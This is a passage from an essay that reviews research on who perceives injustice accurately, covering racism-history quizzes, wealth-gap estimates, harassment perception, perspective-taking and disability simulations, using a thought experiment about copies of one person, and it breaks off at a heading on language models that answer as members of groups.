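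For example, suppose a door in a building Janie has never visited is equally likely to have a button or not. If nothing in her memory or in the question bears on it, her tree will be right half the time, whether it has ten copies or ten billion. Suppose instead that she once read a leaflet about the building, and that such leaflets are right nine times out of ten, whether or not there is a button. Her memory then carries about 0.53 bits about the door, and no tree made from her can be right more than 90 percent of the time. If somebody attaches a photograph of the door to the question, the first copy who looks at it will know whether there is a button. If the copies could phone Elsabeth, the tree would no longer be closed.

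The theorem doesn't rule out a tree working out what follows from what the template already knows. For example, whether a 300-digit number is prime follows from the number itself, so a question that states the number contains all the information needed to answer it. Janie couldn't work out the answer in her head, but a large enough tree of Janies could. The missing button on Elsabeth's floor may be a similar case. If Janie has classes there, she has pushed those doors open many times, and she knows that people in wheelchairs often need their hands for the wheels. Given enough time, a tree might put these facts together. But it probably couldn't work out from Janie's memories how long Elsabeth has to wait there at eight in the morning.

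This also limits what the theorem can show about moral knowledge. If it's wrong to treat a colleague as an inferior, that is presumably true no matter what the world is like. Mutual information measures uncertainty about things that could have turned out differently, so the theorem sets no limit on discovering such a principle by reflection. The theorem does apply to the facts that moral judgments depend on, such as how it feels to rely on strangers every day for four years.

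But Janie has some evidence even about that. She has waited for people, and she has been embarrassed to need help. Her mind is also broadly similar to Elsabeth's, so her own reaction to an imagined morning at the door is some evidence of how Elsabeth feels about a real one. All of this is part of T, and it would be much weaker evidence if people's reactions to the same treatment varied widely. The tree can't have more information about Elsabeth's life than Janie's mind and the question together contain, but the theorem doesn't determine how much that is.

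## Surveys and life histories on who sees injustice accurately

How much Janie can work out about Elsabeth's mornings is partly an empirical question. Suppose a researcher asks a thousand students who use wheelchairs and a thousand who don't how long a wheelchair user typically waits at a door without a button. The wheelchair users say six minutes on average, and the others say one. The researcher can't tell which group is closer to the truth without timing actual waits.

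The stopwatch is an independent standard, since it settles the question without relying on what either group believes. Many surveys about injustice have no such standard. They find that subordinated people see more injustice than other people. The epistemic advantage thesis predicts this result, but we would also expect it if subordinated people were too quick to suspect injustice.

### Real and invented history

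In an early study, the psychologist Jessica Nelson and her colleagues showed people a fictional newspaper story about a racist plot against elected officials. Black participants found a plot against Black officials more believable than white participants did, and they also scored higher on a test of knowledge about real conspiracies against Black Americans. But the test gave credit to anyone inclined to believe any story of racism, so a suspicious person and a well-informed one could get the same score.

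For her dissertation, *The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity in Perception*, Nelson (2010) therefore mixed real events with plausible ones she had made up. She gave a quiz of 30 statements to 230 white students at the University of Kansas and 79 Black students from Kansas, Howard University and Xavier University of Louisiana. They marked each statement true or false and said how certain they were. One real item was about the murder of the civil rights activist Medgar Evers, and an invented one was about Paul Ferguson, supposedly shot outside his Alabama home for trying to integrate professional football.

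Black students recognized 75 percent of the real racist incidents, and white students recognized 50 percent. The two groups fell for the invented incidents about equally often, 30 percent of the time for Black students and 31 percent for white students. Nelson combined the two rates in a standard measure of how well someone can tell a signal from noise:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of real events that a student accepts, F is the share of invented ones, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Students who can't tell real events from invented ones accept both equally often, so they score 0 however suspicious or trusting they are. On racist incidents, the Black students averaged 1.44 and the white students 0.62.

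This is good evidence that one group knew more than the other, but only about the past. The students also rated 14 possible cases of racism in the present, from 1 (not racism at all) to 7 (certainly racism). For systemic cases, such as universities' decisions to end affirmative action, Black students averaged 5.31 and white students 3.76. For isolated incidents, the averages were 5.86 and 4.87. In one isolated incident, a restaurant server attends to all the white customers before the only person of color, though they all came in at the same time. Nelson could mark belief in Paul Ferguson's murder as wrong because it never happened, but ratings of the restaurant case can't be checked this way, because the server is imaginary and there is no record of her motive.

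Students who knew more about past racism also saw more racism in the present, whether they were white or Black, but this knowledge accounted for only part of the difference between the groups. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship, the link between race and seeing systemic racism was 0.53, and it fell to 0.43 once Nelson took quiz knowledge into account. The remaining four-fifths of the link could come from Black students' experiences that the quiz didn't cover, from white students' wish to think well of their country, or from too much suspicion on one side. White students who took more pride in their race tended to know less about the history of racism and to see less systemic racism, which suggests that motives mattered.

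Nelson attributes this knowledge to Black parents who warn their children about racism, to Black newspapers and broadcasters, and to historically Black colleges, many of which require courses in African American studies. Her explanation makes it harder to argue for an in-principle advantage, because a white student could read the same newspapers and take the same courses. The advantage Nelson measured is therefore contingent, and if a template had studied the subject, every copy in the tree would have that knowledge.

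Nelson, Adams and Salter published the study in 2013 as *The Marley Hypothesis*, named after a Bob Marley song about knowing your history. The published sample was slightly smaller (199 white and 74 Black students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance*), but the main results were the same.

Later studies differ on how well these results generalize. *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (Strickhouser, Zell and Harris, 2018) reports two replications at a different institution in another region. The difference in knowledge between Black and white Americans was much smaller than in the original study and not statistically significant, so it couldn't explain why they perceived different amounts of racism. But *Ignoring History, Denying Racism* (Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues, 2018)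 reports a difference in knowledge between Black and white students at a single racially diverse university, and knowledge again helped explain who denied systemic racism. These mixed results make sense if what people know about past racism depends largely on where they went to school.

Zell later found a similar pattern in a study of 463 white adults. Republicans knew less about historical racism than Democrats and perceived less racism today, according to PsyPost's *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism* (2022). Social position in the standpoint theorists' sense can't explain much of this difference between white Republicans and white Democrats.

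In the most recent test, *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression*, Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025) quizzed 205 Black and white Americans on the history of voting rights. Knowledge helped explain the racial difference in perceptions of voter suppression, but only among people whose racial identity was important to them. In a second study of 243 people, a lesson on racist voting policies worked best on people with a weak racial identity. White people with a strong racial identity perceived less racism after the lesson than similar people who hadn't had it, so accurate information about an injustice doesn't always lead people to see more of it.

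### Guessing the wealth gap

Economic inequality between races is easier to check, because the government publishes figures. *Study Finds White People Wildly Overestimate Racial Economic Equality* (Rankin, 2017) reports census data showing that a Black family had $5.04 for every $100 of wealth a white family had, and $57.03 for every $100 of income. *Americans Misperceive Racial Economic Equality* (Kraus, Rucker and Richeson, 2017) compared such figures with the guesses of 1,377 Black and white Americans from the top and bottom of the income distribution. On average, people thought the two races were about 25 percent closer to equality than they were.

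Wealthy white people made the largest errors, as a standpoint theorist would expect. But Black respondents also overestimated present equality between the races, even though they had lived with the disadvantage. They tended to underestimate how equal the races had been in the past.

*Framing, Context, and the Misperception of Black-White Wealth Inequality* found that the tendency to overestimate equality is extremely robust, though its size varies with the question's wording and context. *The Improvement Default* offers one explanation, that people who don't know how something has changed tend to assume it has improved. It suggests that people who live with an inequality will notice if nothing is changing, while others will assume progress. That would give subordinated people an advantage in judging the trend, but the studies tested the assumption of improvement in general, and its application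 to minority groups is a conjecture.

It makes sense that living with inequality wouldn't teach people the size of a national wealth gap. A Black accountant in Atlanta knows what her own family has, and roughly what her neighbors have, but she can't see the savings of white families in Oregon, which economists can estimate from a representative survey. Dror's historians and social scientists have the best evidence on this kind of question, and a copy with a statistical yearbook would answer it better than either group of respondents.

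People can also learn the figures from others. Callaghan, Harouni and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the efficacy of three informational interventions for reducing misperceptions*, gave Americans different kinds of messages about racial inequality. Messages with data on the wealth gap made people's estimates more realistic for at least 18 months. A story about one Black family's struggle with inequality didn't change people's estimates or their explanations of the gap. That counts somewhat against Hannon's hope that vivid stories can teach outsiders what they are missing. However, the study measured beliefs about the gap's size and causes, and a story might still convey how it feels to be disadvantaged by it.

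A critical view of society can even make people less accurate. *The White Ceiling Heuristic and the Underestimation of Asian-American Income* found that people of all backgrounds guessed that Asian Americans earned slightly less than white Americans, when they actually earned more. More education didn't help. The only thing that predicted a larger error was a stronger belief that white people are privileged. People who believe this may well be right in general, but they applied the idea to a case it didn't fit. This suggests that achieving a standpoint includes checking which cases it applies to.

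Government figures are less helpful for judging whether the gap is unfair. *Black Poverty Leads White Americans to Blame Racial Inequality on Black Americans* compared counties with different rates of Black poverty. In counties where the rate was about ten percentage points higher, the odds that white residents believed Black and white Americans had equal opportunities were 13 percent higher, and the odds that Black residents believed it were 11 percent lower. The result for white residents wasn't statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other differences between people and counties. Hispanic residents, also a subordinated group, were like white residents in this respect, with odds 17 percent higher. People who lived near the same poverty drew opposite conclusions from it, and the survey can't show who was right.

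### What men and women call harassment

The largest body of data on how two groups judge the same behavior concerns sexual harassment. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Differences in Perceptions of Sexual Harassment* (Rotundo, Nguyen and Sackett, 2001) combined 62 studies with 33,164 participants. It included only studies that asked people whether a behavior was harassment, and left out those that asked how serious or blameworthy it was.

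They measured the difference between men and women with a statistic called d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Women were more likely to call behavior harassment, with an average d of 0.30. If the ratings in each group follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen woman would see more harassment than a randomly chosen man about 58 percent of the time. With no difference between the groups, it would be 50 percent. The difference varied with the kind of behavior:

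| Behavior | Example | d | Chance that a random woman rates it higher than a random man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual contact | Kissing a colleague | 0.36 | 60% |
| Contempt for women or men in general | Jokes based on stereotypes | 0.34 | 60% |
| Contempt aimed at the person | Belittling her competence | 0.33 | 59% |
| Pressure for dates | Asking again after she refuses | 0.28 | 58% |
| Sexual propositions | Proposing an affair | 0.18 | 55% |
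| Sexual coercion | Threatening to punish her if she refuses | 0.18 | 55% |
| Nonsexual contact | A congratulatory hug | 0.14 | 54% |

Twenty years later, *An updated examination of gender differences in sexual harassment perception* (2024) combined 72 results from 27,767 people and found almost the same average difference, 0.33. A second study repeated the questions from two older surveys and found that both men and women now count more behavior as harassment.

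The difference is small on average, so a great many men see harassment where some women don't. Gender clearly doesn't determine how someone judges a case, and a man can judge it as most women do. But disagreements about particular acts can be larger than the average suggests. Rotundo and colleagues cite a 1985 survey by Barbara Gutek in which 89 percent of women and 59 percent of men considered sexual touching harassment.

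American courts traditionally asked whether a reasonable person would find a workplace hostile, but in *Ellison v. Brady* (1991) a federal court asked whether a reasonable woman would. Rotundo and colleagues concluded that the difference they had found between men and women was too small to give this standard strong support. That conclusion seems too quick, because two groups can agree on 90 cases out of 100 while one of them is consistently right about the other ten, which are probably the ones that end up in court. Whether courts should prefer women's judgment depends on who is right when men and women disagree, which the size of the average difference doesn't show.

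It's hard to say what would show who sees injustice more accurately. If researchers treated the majority view among women as the correct answer, women would be more accurate by definition. A better test could draw on Walter and Mossner's argument that harassment depends partly on how its targets can experience it. A researcher could film real conversations at work, ask the women in them which remarks they found degrading, and see whether men or women who watched the film guessed their answers more accurately. The women's reports would be an independent standard for how the remarks felt, but they wouldn't settle whether the man who made the remarks had done anything wrong.

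A survey can check whether people know the facts their moral judgments depend on. It can also check whether those judgments are consistent, for example by changing the sexes in a story and seeing whether people still think the boss behaved badly. But two people can know the same facts and be equally consistent, yet disagree about how much a joke matters, and a survey can't show which of them is right.

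History offers some evidence for the epistemic advantage thesis, because some moral questions are now about as settled as such questions get. If somebody had polled Americans about slavery in 1850, enslaved people would surely have come closer to the truth than slaveholders, and anyone who thinks the slaveholders were wrong should count this in the thesis's favor. But this example uses our own moral beliefs as the standard. It is also a case that a subordinated group won, and a fair test would have to include the moral claims by subordinated groups that everybody has since rejected. The more recent increase in what both sexes call harassment is harder to use as evidence, because the surveys would look the same whether everyone had learned something, as many people would say, or had become oversensitive.

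### People who have lived in two positions

Differences between men and women may also have other causes, such as the jobs they do. Accounts from people who have lived as both avoid part of this problem. The writer Julia Serano described her gender transition in *Whipping Girl* (2007). As Walter and Mossner recount, she had always felt feminine, and she had known in an "anemic" sense that women face discrimination. But she had assumed that men who harassed women were just expressing sexual interest in a rude and adolescent way. After her transition, she encountered what she called "enraged venom in their voices and fury in their faces".

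Serano learned how harassment feels, but she also changed her mind about what the men were doing, which bears on how sexism works. Dror would expect such cases to be rare. He could reply that anyone could have observed the fury, and that a man who listened carefully to women could have learned of it. Serano's case still suggests that a sympathetic and fairly well-informed outsider can have the wrong explanation for something they know happens, and no reason to look for another.

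Serano's memoir is limited evidence, though, because she is one person judging her earlier beliefs from memory. Some of what she came to understand may also have come from reading and growing older during the years she transitioned, rather than from men's behavior toward her.

The sociologist Kristen Schilt interviewed 29 trans men for *Just One of the Guys?* (2006), many of whom had worked as women before they transitioned. She borrowed Collins's phrase "outsider within" to describe what they could see. Many found that colleagues gave them more authority and respect as men, sometimes in the same job. One of them, a lawyer called Thomas, had previously worked as Susan. A lawyer from another firm, who didn't know that Thomas and Susan were the same person, congratulated Thomas's boss on getting rid of Susan, whom he called incompetent, and said the new man was delightful.

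A woman in that office might have suspected that the visiting lawyer underrated her because of her sex, but she couldn't have ruled out that her work was worse. Thomas could nearly rule that out, because he had done the work both times. Most of the men in Schilt's study saw the advantage clearly only once they had it, so their insight came from comparing two positions rather than from being subordinated. Tall white men reported more advantages than short men and men of color.

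It also takes very little moral theory to see from Thomas's story that something was wrong. Most people already think it's unfair to judge the same work differently depending on the sex of the person who did it. Thomas gained derivative moral knowledge in Fraser's sense.

Pay provides something closer to an independent standard. In *Before and After* (2008), Schilt and the economist Matthew Wiswall surveyed trans people about their earnings. Trans women's pay fell by nearly a third after they transitioned, while trans men's rose slightly. The sample was small and people reported their own earnings, but pay is harder to misread than a colleague's tone. Some of the fall may reflect prejudice against trans women in particular, so it doesn't measure how employers treat women in general.

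### How good a disabled person's life is

In the examples so far, outsiders mostly underestimated how bad things are for other people. With disability, they often seem to overestimate it. In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 percent said that their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because most outsiders think such lives are undesirable. In their interviews, people with a good quality of life stood out for having found a balance between body, mind and spirit, and for having good relationships with the people around them.

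If Janie's copies imagined being Elsabeth, they might therefore overlook the door buttons and conclude that Elsabeth's life as a whole is much sadder than it is. Both mistakes matter morally, because a college that overlooks the buttons won't install them, and hospital staff who think wheelchair users have miserable lives may try less hard to save them.

People disagree about whether disabled people's reports reflect insight or adaptation. The economist Amartya Sen warned in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that people with very little may learn to take pleasure in "small mercies", so their contentment is weak evidence that their lives are going well. His warning is related to the worry about internalized oppression. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies that we have no good reason to distrust disabled people's testimony as adaptation unless we already assume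 that disability is bad for people.

Barnes seems right that nobody should dismiss the reports just because they are surprising. But adaptation needn't involve a mistake. Someone who can no longer run may come to enjoy playing the piano as much as she enjoyed running. She has adapted, and her life is going well. Adaptation is worrying when she stops noticing something that is still bad for her, such as treatable pain. An overall rating of "good" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of adaptation.

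Even people who have been in both positions may not settle the matter. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues asked people to rate life with a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Patients whose colostomies had been reversed rated life with one lower than patients who still had one. Perhaps the former patients had forgotten how well they coped, or perhaps the current patients were making the best of things. Having lived in a position doesn't ensure that a person will always remember accurately what it was like, so it is also less certain how much a template would remember of an earlier life.

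### Fathers of daughters

Most men will never live as women, but many raise daughters. Parents mostly don't choose the sex of their children, so among men with the same number of children, chance largely determines who has more daughters. This gives researchers an unusually clean comparison. If men with more daughters consistently vote differently from men with fewer, the daughters are probably the reason.

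In *Female Socialization* (2008), the economist Ebonya Washington applied this idea to the United States Congress. Among members with the same number of children, those with more daughters voted more liberally, especially on reproductive rights. In *Identifying Judicial Empathy* (2015), the political scientists Adam Glynn and Maya Sen studied 224 federal appeals judges and nearly a thousand cases involving gender. Judges with at least one daughter voted in a more feminist direction than judges with only sons, and the effect came mainly from men appointed by Republican presidents.

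If the effect is real, outsiders who are close to somebody with the relevant experience can learn something that changes their judgments. But a judge may just want the law to be good for his daughter, which would be partiality rather than knowledge. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right, and a more liberal vote isn't automatically more accurate.

The finding about Congress has also not held up well. Mia Costa and colleagues tested it again in *Family Ties?* (2019) and didn't find that having daughters made congressmen more supportive of women's interests. One possible reason is that members of Congress now vote with their party so consistently that family life has little effect on their votes. A congressman might have learned a great deal from his daughter about how men treat her at work and still have voted as his party's leaders asked.

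## Experiments on imagining and simulating other people's lives

A copy of Janie who has never had to wait at a door can still imagine waiting at one, much as another copy noticed the stairs on the route to class by imagining the trip in a wheelchair. Psychologists have tested how well this works by asking people to imagine someone else's point of view or by having them experience a small part of that person's situation.

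### Imagining people and asking them

Most people expect imagining another person's perspective to help them understand that person. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley gave 336 online workers descriptions of tests of how well people understand others. They asked who would do better, people who put themselves in the other person's shoes or people with no special instructions. About 68 percent chose the first group.

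The researchers then ran the comparison in 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers from pictures or short videos. They named the emotion in a face or posture, distinguished real smiles from fake ones, or decided who was lying. Some first read an instruction to adopt the stranger's perspective "as if you were that person". These participants reported trying harder to do so than the others and generally took longer, but they scored slightly worse (d = −0.26).

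A stranger's face gives people little information to base their imagining on. In the next nine experiments, people mostly predicted the answers of a romantic partner or of someone they had just met and talked to. For example, they guessed how much a partner liked each of 37 activities, such as bowling or doing the dishes. The partner answered the same questions, so the researchers could check the guesses against the partner's own answers.

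They scored the guesses in three ways. Suppose Ann's husband rates three activities 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and she guesses 3, 5 and 7:

- Distance: her guesses are 1 point off on average.
- Exact matches: she has none.
- Correlation: she gets a perfect 1, because her guesses rise and fall exactly as his answers do.

People who tried to imagine their partner's perspective were slightly less accurate on the distance measure and no more accurate on the other two. Across the 25 experiments, the combined effect was d = −0.23. If scores are normally distributed, someone told to imagine would score higher than someone without the instruction about 44 percent of the time. Few individual experiments showed a clear effect, though, and one test of fake smiles favored imagining, so it's safer to conclude that the instruction didn't help than that it made people less accurate.

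The instruction did change how people thought. In one task, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue box and leaves, and her sister moves it to a red one without Vicki knowing. People who took Vicki's perspective were less likely to expect her to look in the red box. But being less self-centered doesn't always make someone more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite an older study of married couples, who would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that their spouse agreed with them. Similarly, if somebody tells Janie's copies that Elsabeth sees the building differently, they can stop assuming that she sees it as they do, but whatever they assume instead will also come from Janie.

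The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. The researchers recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements of opinion. Before predicting, some wrote for five minutes about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

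| Preparation | Average distance | Exact matches out of 20 | Matches they thought they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing on a seven-point scale would give about three exact matches, so the people who imagined their partner's day did only slightly better than chance on that measure. They thought they had more than three times as many matches as they did. When people rated their confidence directly, those who had asked were no more confident than those who had only imagined.

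The people who asked had heard most of the answers, so it isn't surprising that asking worked. They still had to turn the answers from words into numbers, but this was a much easier task. On statements they hadn't discussed, they did no better than people who could use any strategy. The researchers had expected this because they chose largely unrelated statements. Elsabeth's opinions about doors, bathrooms and fire drills are probably more closely related, so Janie could learn something about all of them by asking about one.

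Asking did better because it brought in new information. Imagining only rearranges the information a person already has, and a closed tree can do no more than that. But the people in the comparison groups were already trying to work out what somebody else thought, so the experiments don't show that imagination is useless to a person who would otherwise not think about the other person at all. Eyal and colleagues say it might, for example, remind a politician to consider what he already knows about citizens' attitudes before proposing a policy. Janie's copy found the stairs this way. She knew about stairs and wheelchairs but had never had a reason to think about them together.

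A later review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, similarly suggests that taking another person's perspective improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and that asking the person directly is the most widely effective method.

### Hester's defense of imagination

Hester's *Sight Beyond Site* (2024) defends imagination from within feminist theory. She accepts that social position shapes what people imagine, but denies that it confines them to what they have lived through. She starts from the fact that nobody experiences a whole social system. Elsabeth, for example, encounters a heavy door, but not the budget meeting, the building code or the architect's habits. To connect them with the door, she has to reason about things she has never seen, and Hester holds that this kind of reasoning always involves imagination.

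Lived experience isn't enough even for the people who are oppressed. Hester points out that feminists wouldn't have needed consciousness-raising groups if women could learn the truth about their position directly from their own lives. She quotes the philosopher Olúfémi O. Táíwò's remark that "Oppression is not a prep school." Like Tilton and Dror, she worries that the opposite view gives people an excuse to ignore everyone else's problems.

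This is a good argument against treating experience as the limit of knowledge, and Eyal's results don't contradict it. Janie could understand quite well how a college comes to build inaccessible classrooms without being any good at predicting how a particular person feels about bowling. But the objection to HCH depends on whether she can judge how much the waiting matters to Elsabeth, which is closer to what Eyal and colleagues tested.

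Hester also explains how imagination goes wrong, using the psychologist Jean Piaget's distinction between assimilation, which means fitting new information into what you already believe, and accommodation, which means changing your beliefs to make sense of it. Suppose Janie hears that Elsabeth hates it when strangers open doors for her. If Janie decides that Elsabeth must be shy, she has assimilated the information. To accommodate it, she might have to reconsider whether a favor that someone can't do without is really a favor. People can assimilate without noticing and feel that they have understood. Hester also agrees with one of Toole's earlier papers that people's perspectives get harder to imagine as the social distance from them grows.

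The practice Hester recommends comes from Italian activists, who called it "rooting" and "shifting". Each person in a conversation stays aware of her own position (rooting) and tries to put herself in the position of the person she's talking to (shifting). The other person is present and can object when the shifting goes wrong, but when one of Janie's copies tries to put herself in Elsabeth's position, she can check her attempt only against Janie's idea of Elsabeth.

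Hester thinks that marginalized people often get more practice at imagining other people's lives. She cites the critic Frankie Huang, who observes that people of color grow up watching films about white people and learn to see themselves in those stories, while white critics rarely have to do the reverse. If this skill carries over to real people, some templates would be better than others at imagining lives they haven't led. That is plausible, but Huang's observation is about audiences, and being moved by a character doesn't mean understanding a real person accurately. Experimenters could test the idea by having Black and white strangers predict each other's answers and comparing their accuracy.

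### Judging pain while in pain

Sometimes a person who imagines another life knows the facts about it but doesn't feel what it is like. Vanello's argument about victims needed evidence that a vivid sense of their pain would change people's moral judgments. *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), by the psychologists Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and George Loewenstein, provides some.

In four experiments, people judged interrogation tactics. Some of them were feeling a mild version of the pain caused by the tactic they were judging, and they were more likely to call it torture or unethical. For example, a person with her arm in ice water would be more likely to say that it's torture to keep a prisoner in a freezing cell. A person in a warm room also knows that cold hurts, but she doesn't feel it, and that difference in feeling affects the moral judgment.

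The difference could arise because people in pain overestimate how much the tactic hurts, because comfortable people underestimate it, or both. The researchers concluded from their fourth experiment that comfortable people underestimate it. Legal definitions of torture almost always depend on how severe the pain is, so somebody who underestimates the pain will misapply the definition even if she agrees with it. Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing that experience can improve a moral judgment as well as change it.

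But a feeling can also change a judgment without improving it. *The Perils of Playing Blind*, an article about simulating blindness, describes an earlier study in which people watched a man wolf down cheeseburgers. They judged him less harshly when they were hungry. Hunger may have helped them understand him, or it may only have made them readier to excuse something they wanted to do. The usual explanation for such results is that people judge others partly by how they think they would react in the same situation. If so, an angry man will probably judge a punch too leniently, for the same reason that a person in pain judges torture strictly.

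The torture experiments also don't support the idea that the advantage belongs to a social position, since anybody can gain it by putting an arm in ice water. Everyone who took part had presumably been cold, tired or in pain before, but those memories didn't lead the comfortable participants to see torture the same way as those in pain at the time. A template who had once suffered something might therefore remember that it was terrible and still give it too little weight.

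### Wearing a blindfold

If a mild dose of pain helps people judge pain, briefly imitating a disability might help them judge what disabled people need. Many teachers have students wear blindfolds or use wheelchairs for a while for this reason. In the National Federation of the Blind's *The Impact of Disability Simulations*, the psychologist Arielle Silverman recalls that many educators were confident these exercises promote understanding, while many blind people opposed them. She decided to find out who was right. This is close to what Harding recommends, since the research question came from the objections of the people concerned.

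Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, found that simulating blindness can backfire. People who had simulated it judged blind people less capable than other participants did. According to the National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Simulations* (2017), about half of the students in the study who had worn blindfolds thought that blind people have trouble living independently in their own home, compared with about a third of those who hadn't. The blindfolded students also expected to take longer to adjust if they became blind themselves, and to be more limited by it.

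Silverman and colleagues explain this by noting that the exercise leaves out how people adapt to a disability. A student who puts on a blindfold finds out what it's like to have just become blind. She bumps into furniture and spills water, and takes the blindfold off before she has learned to do anything well. A woman who has been blind for twenty years knows how to cross the street and cook dinner. The student feels that she now understands what being blind is like, but her vivid experience was of a different situation.

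Michelle Nario-Redmond and colleagues tested other simulations in *Crip for a day*, comparing students' answers before and after. In one experiment, undergraduates simulated dyslexia, hearing impairment or a mobility impairment in a public part of their campus. In another, 50 undergraduates with and without disabilities simulated low vision, hearing impairment and dyslexia in a laboratory. Students in both experiments felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless afterward, and were more aware that they could become disabled themselves. They also felt warmer toward disabled people, but their attitudes about interacting with them didn't improve.

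*Crip for a day* (2017), a summary from Division 22, the American Psychological Association's division of rehabilitation psychology, reports a result especially relevant to Elsabeth's college. The students felt more sympathy afterwards, but they were no more willing to volunteer to make their campus more accessible.

Silverman suggested that a simulation should teach people good strategies for adapting to blindness, and that friendships with disabled people would help too, according to CU Boulder, where she did the research. The university adds that the world isn't built for people with disabilities. A short simulation makes this easy to miss. If Janie borrowed a wheelchair for an afternoon, she would have so much trouble steering that she might blame the chair for problems the building causes. Elsabeth steers without thinking, so she can tell which problems come from the door.

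### People who have been through it

One might expect people who have lived through a hardship to be its best judges, and older studies often support this. For example, people who had acne as teenagers felt more compassion for a teenager with acne, and people who were abused as children said they would be more likely to step in if they saw a child being abused. *Suffering and compassion* likewise linked past adversity to greater compassion, and compassion to helping others.

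Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) describe an important exception in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, which examines how people who have endured something judge a person who fails to endure it. Their first study took place at a "polar plunge" near Chicago, where people jump into icy water. The 54 participants read about Pat, who wants to take the plunge but finds the cold unbearable and goes home. Those who read about him within a week after their own plunge felt less compassion for him than those who read about him while waiting for theirs (3.5 compared with 4.6 on a seven-point scale), and more contempt (3.0 compared with 1.9).

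The researchers thought that people who have got through something forget how hard it felt but remember that they managed it. Alternatively, the water may have been less awful than people feared, and those who had already been in it knew this. To test this, the researchers gave students an exhausting 20-minute memory test and had them rate the competence of an employee who was too tired to finish it. Students still taking the test rated him at 54 out of 100, students who had never taken it gave him 47, and students who had taken it a week earlier gave him 42. The first and last groups had both experienced the test, but only the first was tired when rating him.

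A third study, with 227 participants, found the same order for unemployment. Participants read about a man who can't find work and starts selling drugs. Currently unemployed participants felt the most compassion for him (5.2 on a seven-point scale), followed by those who had never been unemployed (4.8) and those who had been unemployed but found work (4.4). This last group also thought unemployment was easier to overcome than the other groups did.

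These two studies are weaker evidence against the value of experience than they seem. In both, the main statistical test compared people with past experience to the other two groups combined, so much of the difference comes from how kind people still going through the hardship were. People who had been unemployed and people who never had been differed by less than half a point. People who have found work also know that they got through unemployment, which job seekers don't know yet, so the groups didn't have quite the same information.

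The fourth study directly compared people who had been bullied with people who hadn't. Its 323 participants read about a bullied teenager. When the boy lashed out and injured other students, participants who had been bullied felt less compassion for him than those who hadn't (4.9 compared with 5.4). When he kept enduring the bullying, they felt slightly more (6.0 compared with 5.7), though this difference was too small to be statistically reliable. When he lashed out because he was grieving for a sibling, having been bullied made no clear difference. So past experience made people less patient with someone who handled the same problem badly, rather than harsher in general.

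Most people don't expect this. In the last study, 99 of 112 people thought a teacher who had overcome bullying would punish the bullied boy more leniently than one who had never experienced it.

The studies don't show whose judgment was better. A person who overcame unemployment may be right that a man out of work needn't sell drugs. But she may instead be harsh because she has forgotten how desperate she felt. Smith's former colostomy patients may have made the opposite mistake and remembered a hardship as worse than it was. Either mistake would be a problem for a plan to improve an HCH tree by choosing a template who used to live in a subordinated position, unless the template had a diary from that time to check their memories against.

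It's less of a problem for Elsabeth, because she is still waiting at doors. The studies of exhaustion and unemployment suggest that people in her situation will be kinder than anyone else to a fellow student who gives up and drops out.

### Minutes in a laboratory and years in a life

The experiments with pain and the memory test have a major advantage over the life histories because the researchers decided who would feel pain or exhaustion. They could therefore be fairly sure that these feelings caused the difference in judgment. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be poor or disabled for ten years. People who have escaped unemployment may differ from people still looking for work in many ways besides their memories, such as savings or luck.

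But a short task can't include repetition. Suppose a researcher makes Janie wait two minutes for a stranger to open a door. She will probably find it mildly annoying, and she'll be right about that one wait. Elsabeth's complaint is about waiting every day for four years and arranging her life around it. Janie would get the wrong answer if she multiplied her own annoyance by the number of school days and people either got used to the waiting or were worn down by it. She can't learn from the experiment which of these happens.

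In one of Eyal's experiments, people predicted the opinions of their own partner and of a stranger they had just met. When they weren't told to imagine the other person's perspective, the correlation between their guesses and the real answers was 0.33 for partners and 0.07 for strangers. Telling them to imagine it made no reliable difference to either. This is a small hint that people learn things about a partner over years together that they don't learn from a few minutes of imagining, though the couples in the final experiment still had plenty to learn by asking.

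Living with someone isn't the same as living in their position. L. A. Paul claims that some experiences change who a person is, but those changes are much larger than any a laboratory can produce. A better test would follow people over time. Researchers could ask several thousand students how long wheelchair users wait at doors and what a college owes them, then ask again years later, after some of the students had become disabled. By timing the waits, researchers could check whether those students' estimates had become more accurate. If the achievement thesis is right, all the students who became disabled should know more about the doors, but those who had also worked with other disabled people should be better at explaining why the doors are like that.

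## Studies of AI systems that stand in for many people

Following thousands of students for years would be slow and expensive, so some researchers hope to ask a language model instead. They tell the model to answer as a blind person would, or as one particular woman from Ohio would, and use its answers in place of real people's. One model then supplies the judgments for many kinds of people, and researchers can compare its answers with those people's own.

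A language model differs from a copy of one person because it has learned from the writing of a huge number of people, including wheelchair users who have complained about doors. It starts with much more testimony than Janie has, but it has never pushed a door open, and its makers trained it to predict likely words and then to follow instructions. If it represents Elsabeth badly, the cause may be its training, which Janie's copies wouldn't share, and if it represents her well, it may be drawing on things Janie never read.

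### Answering as a member of a group

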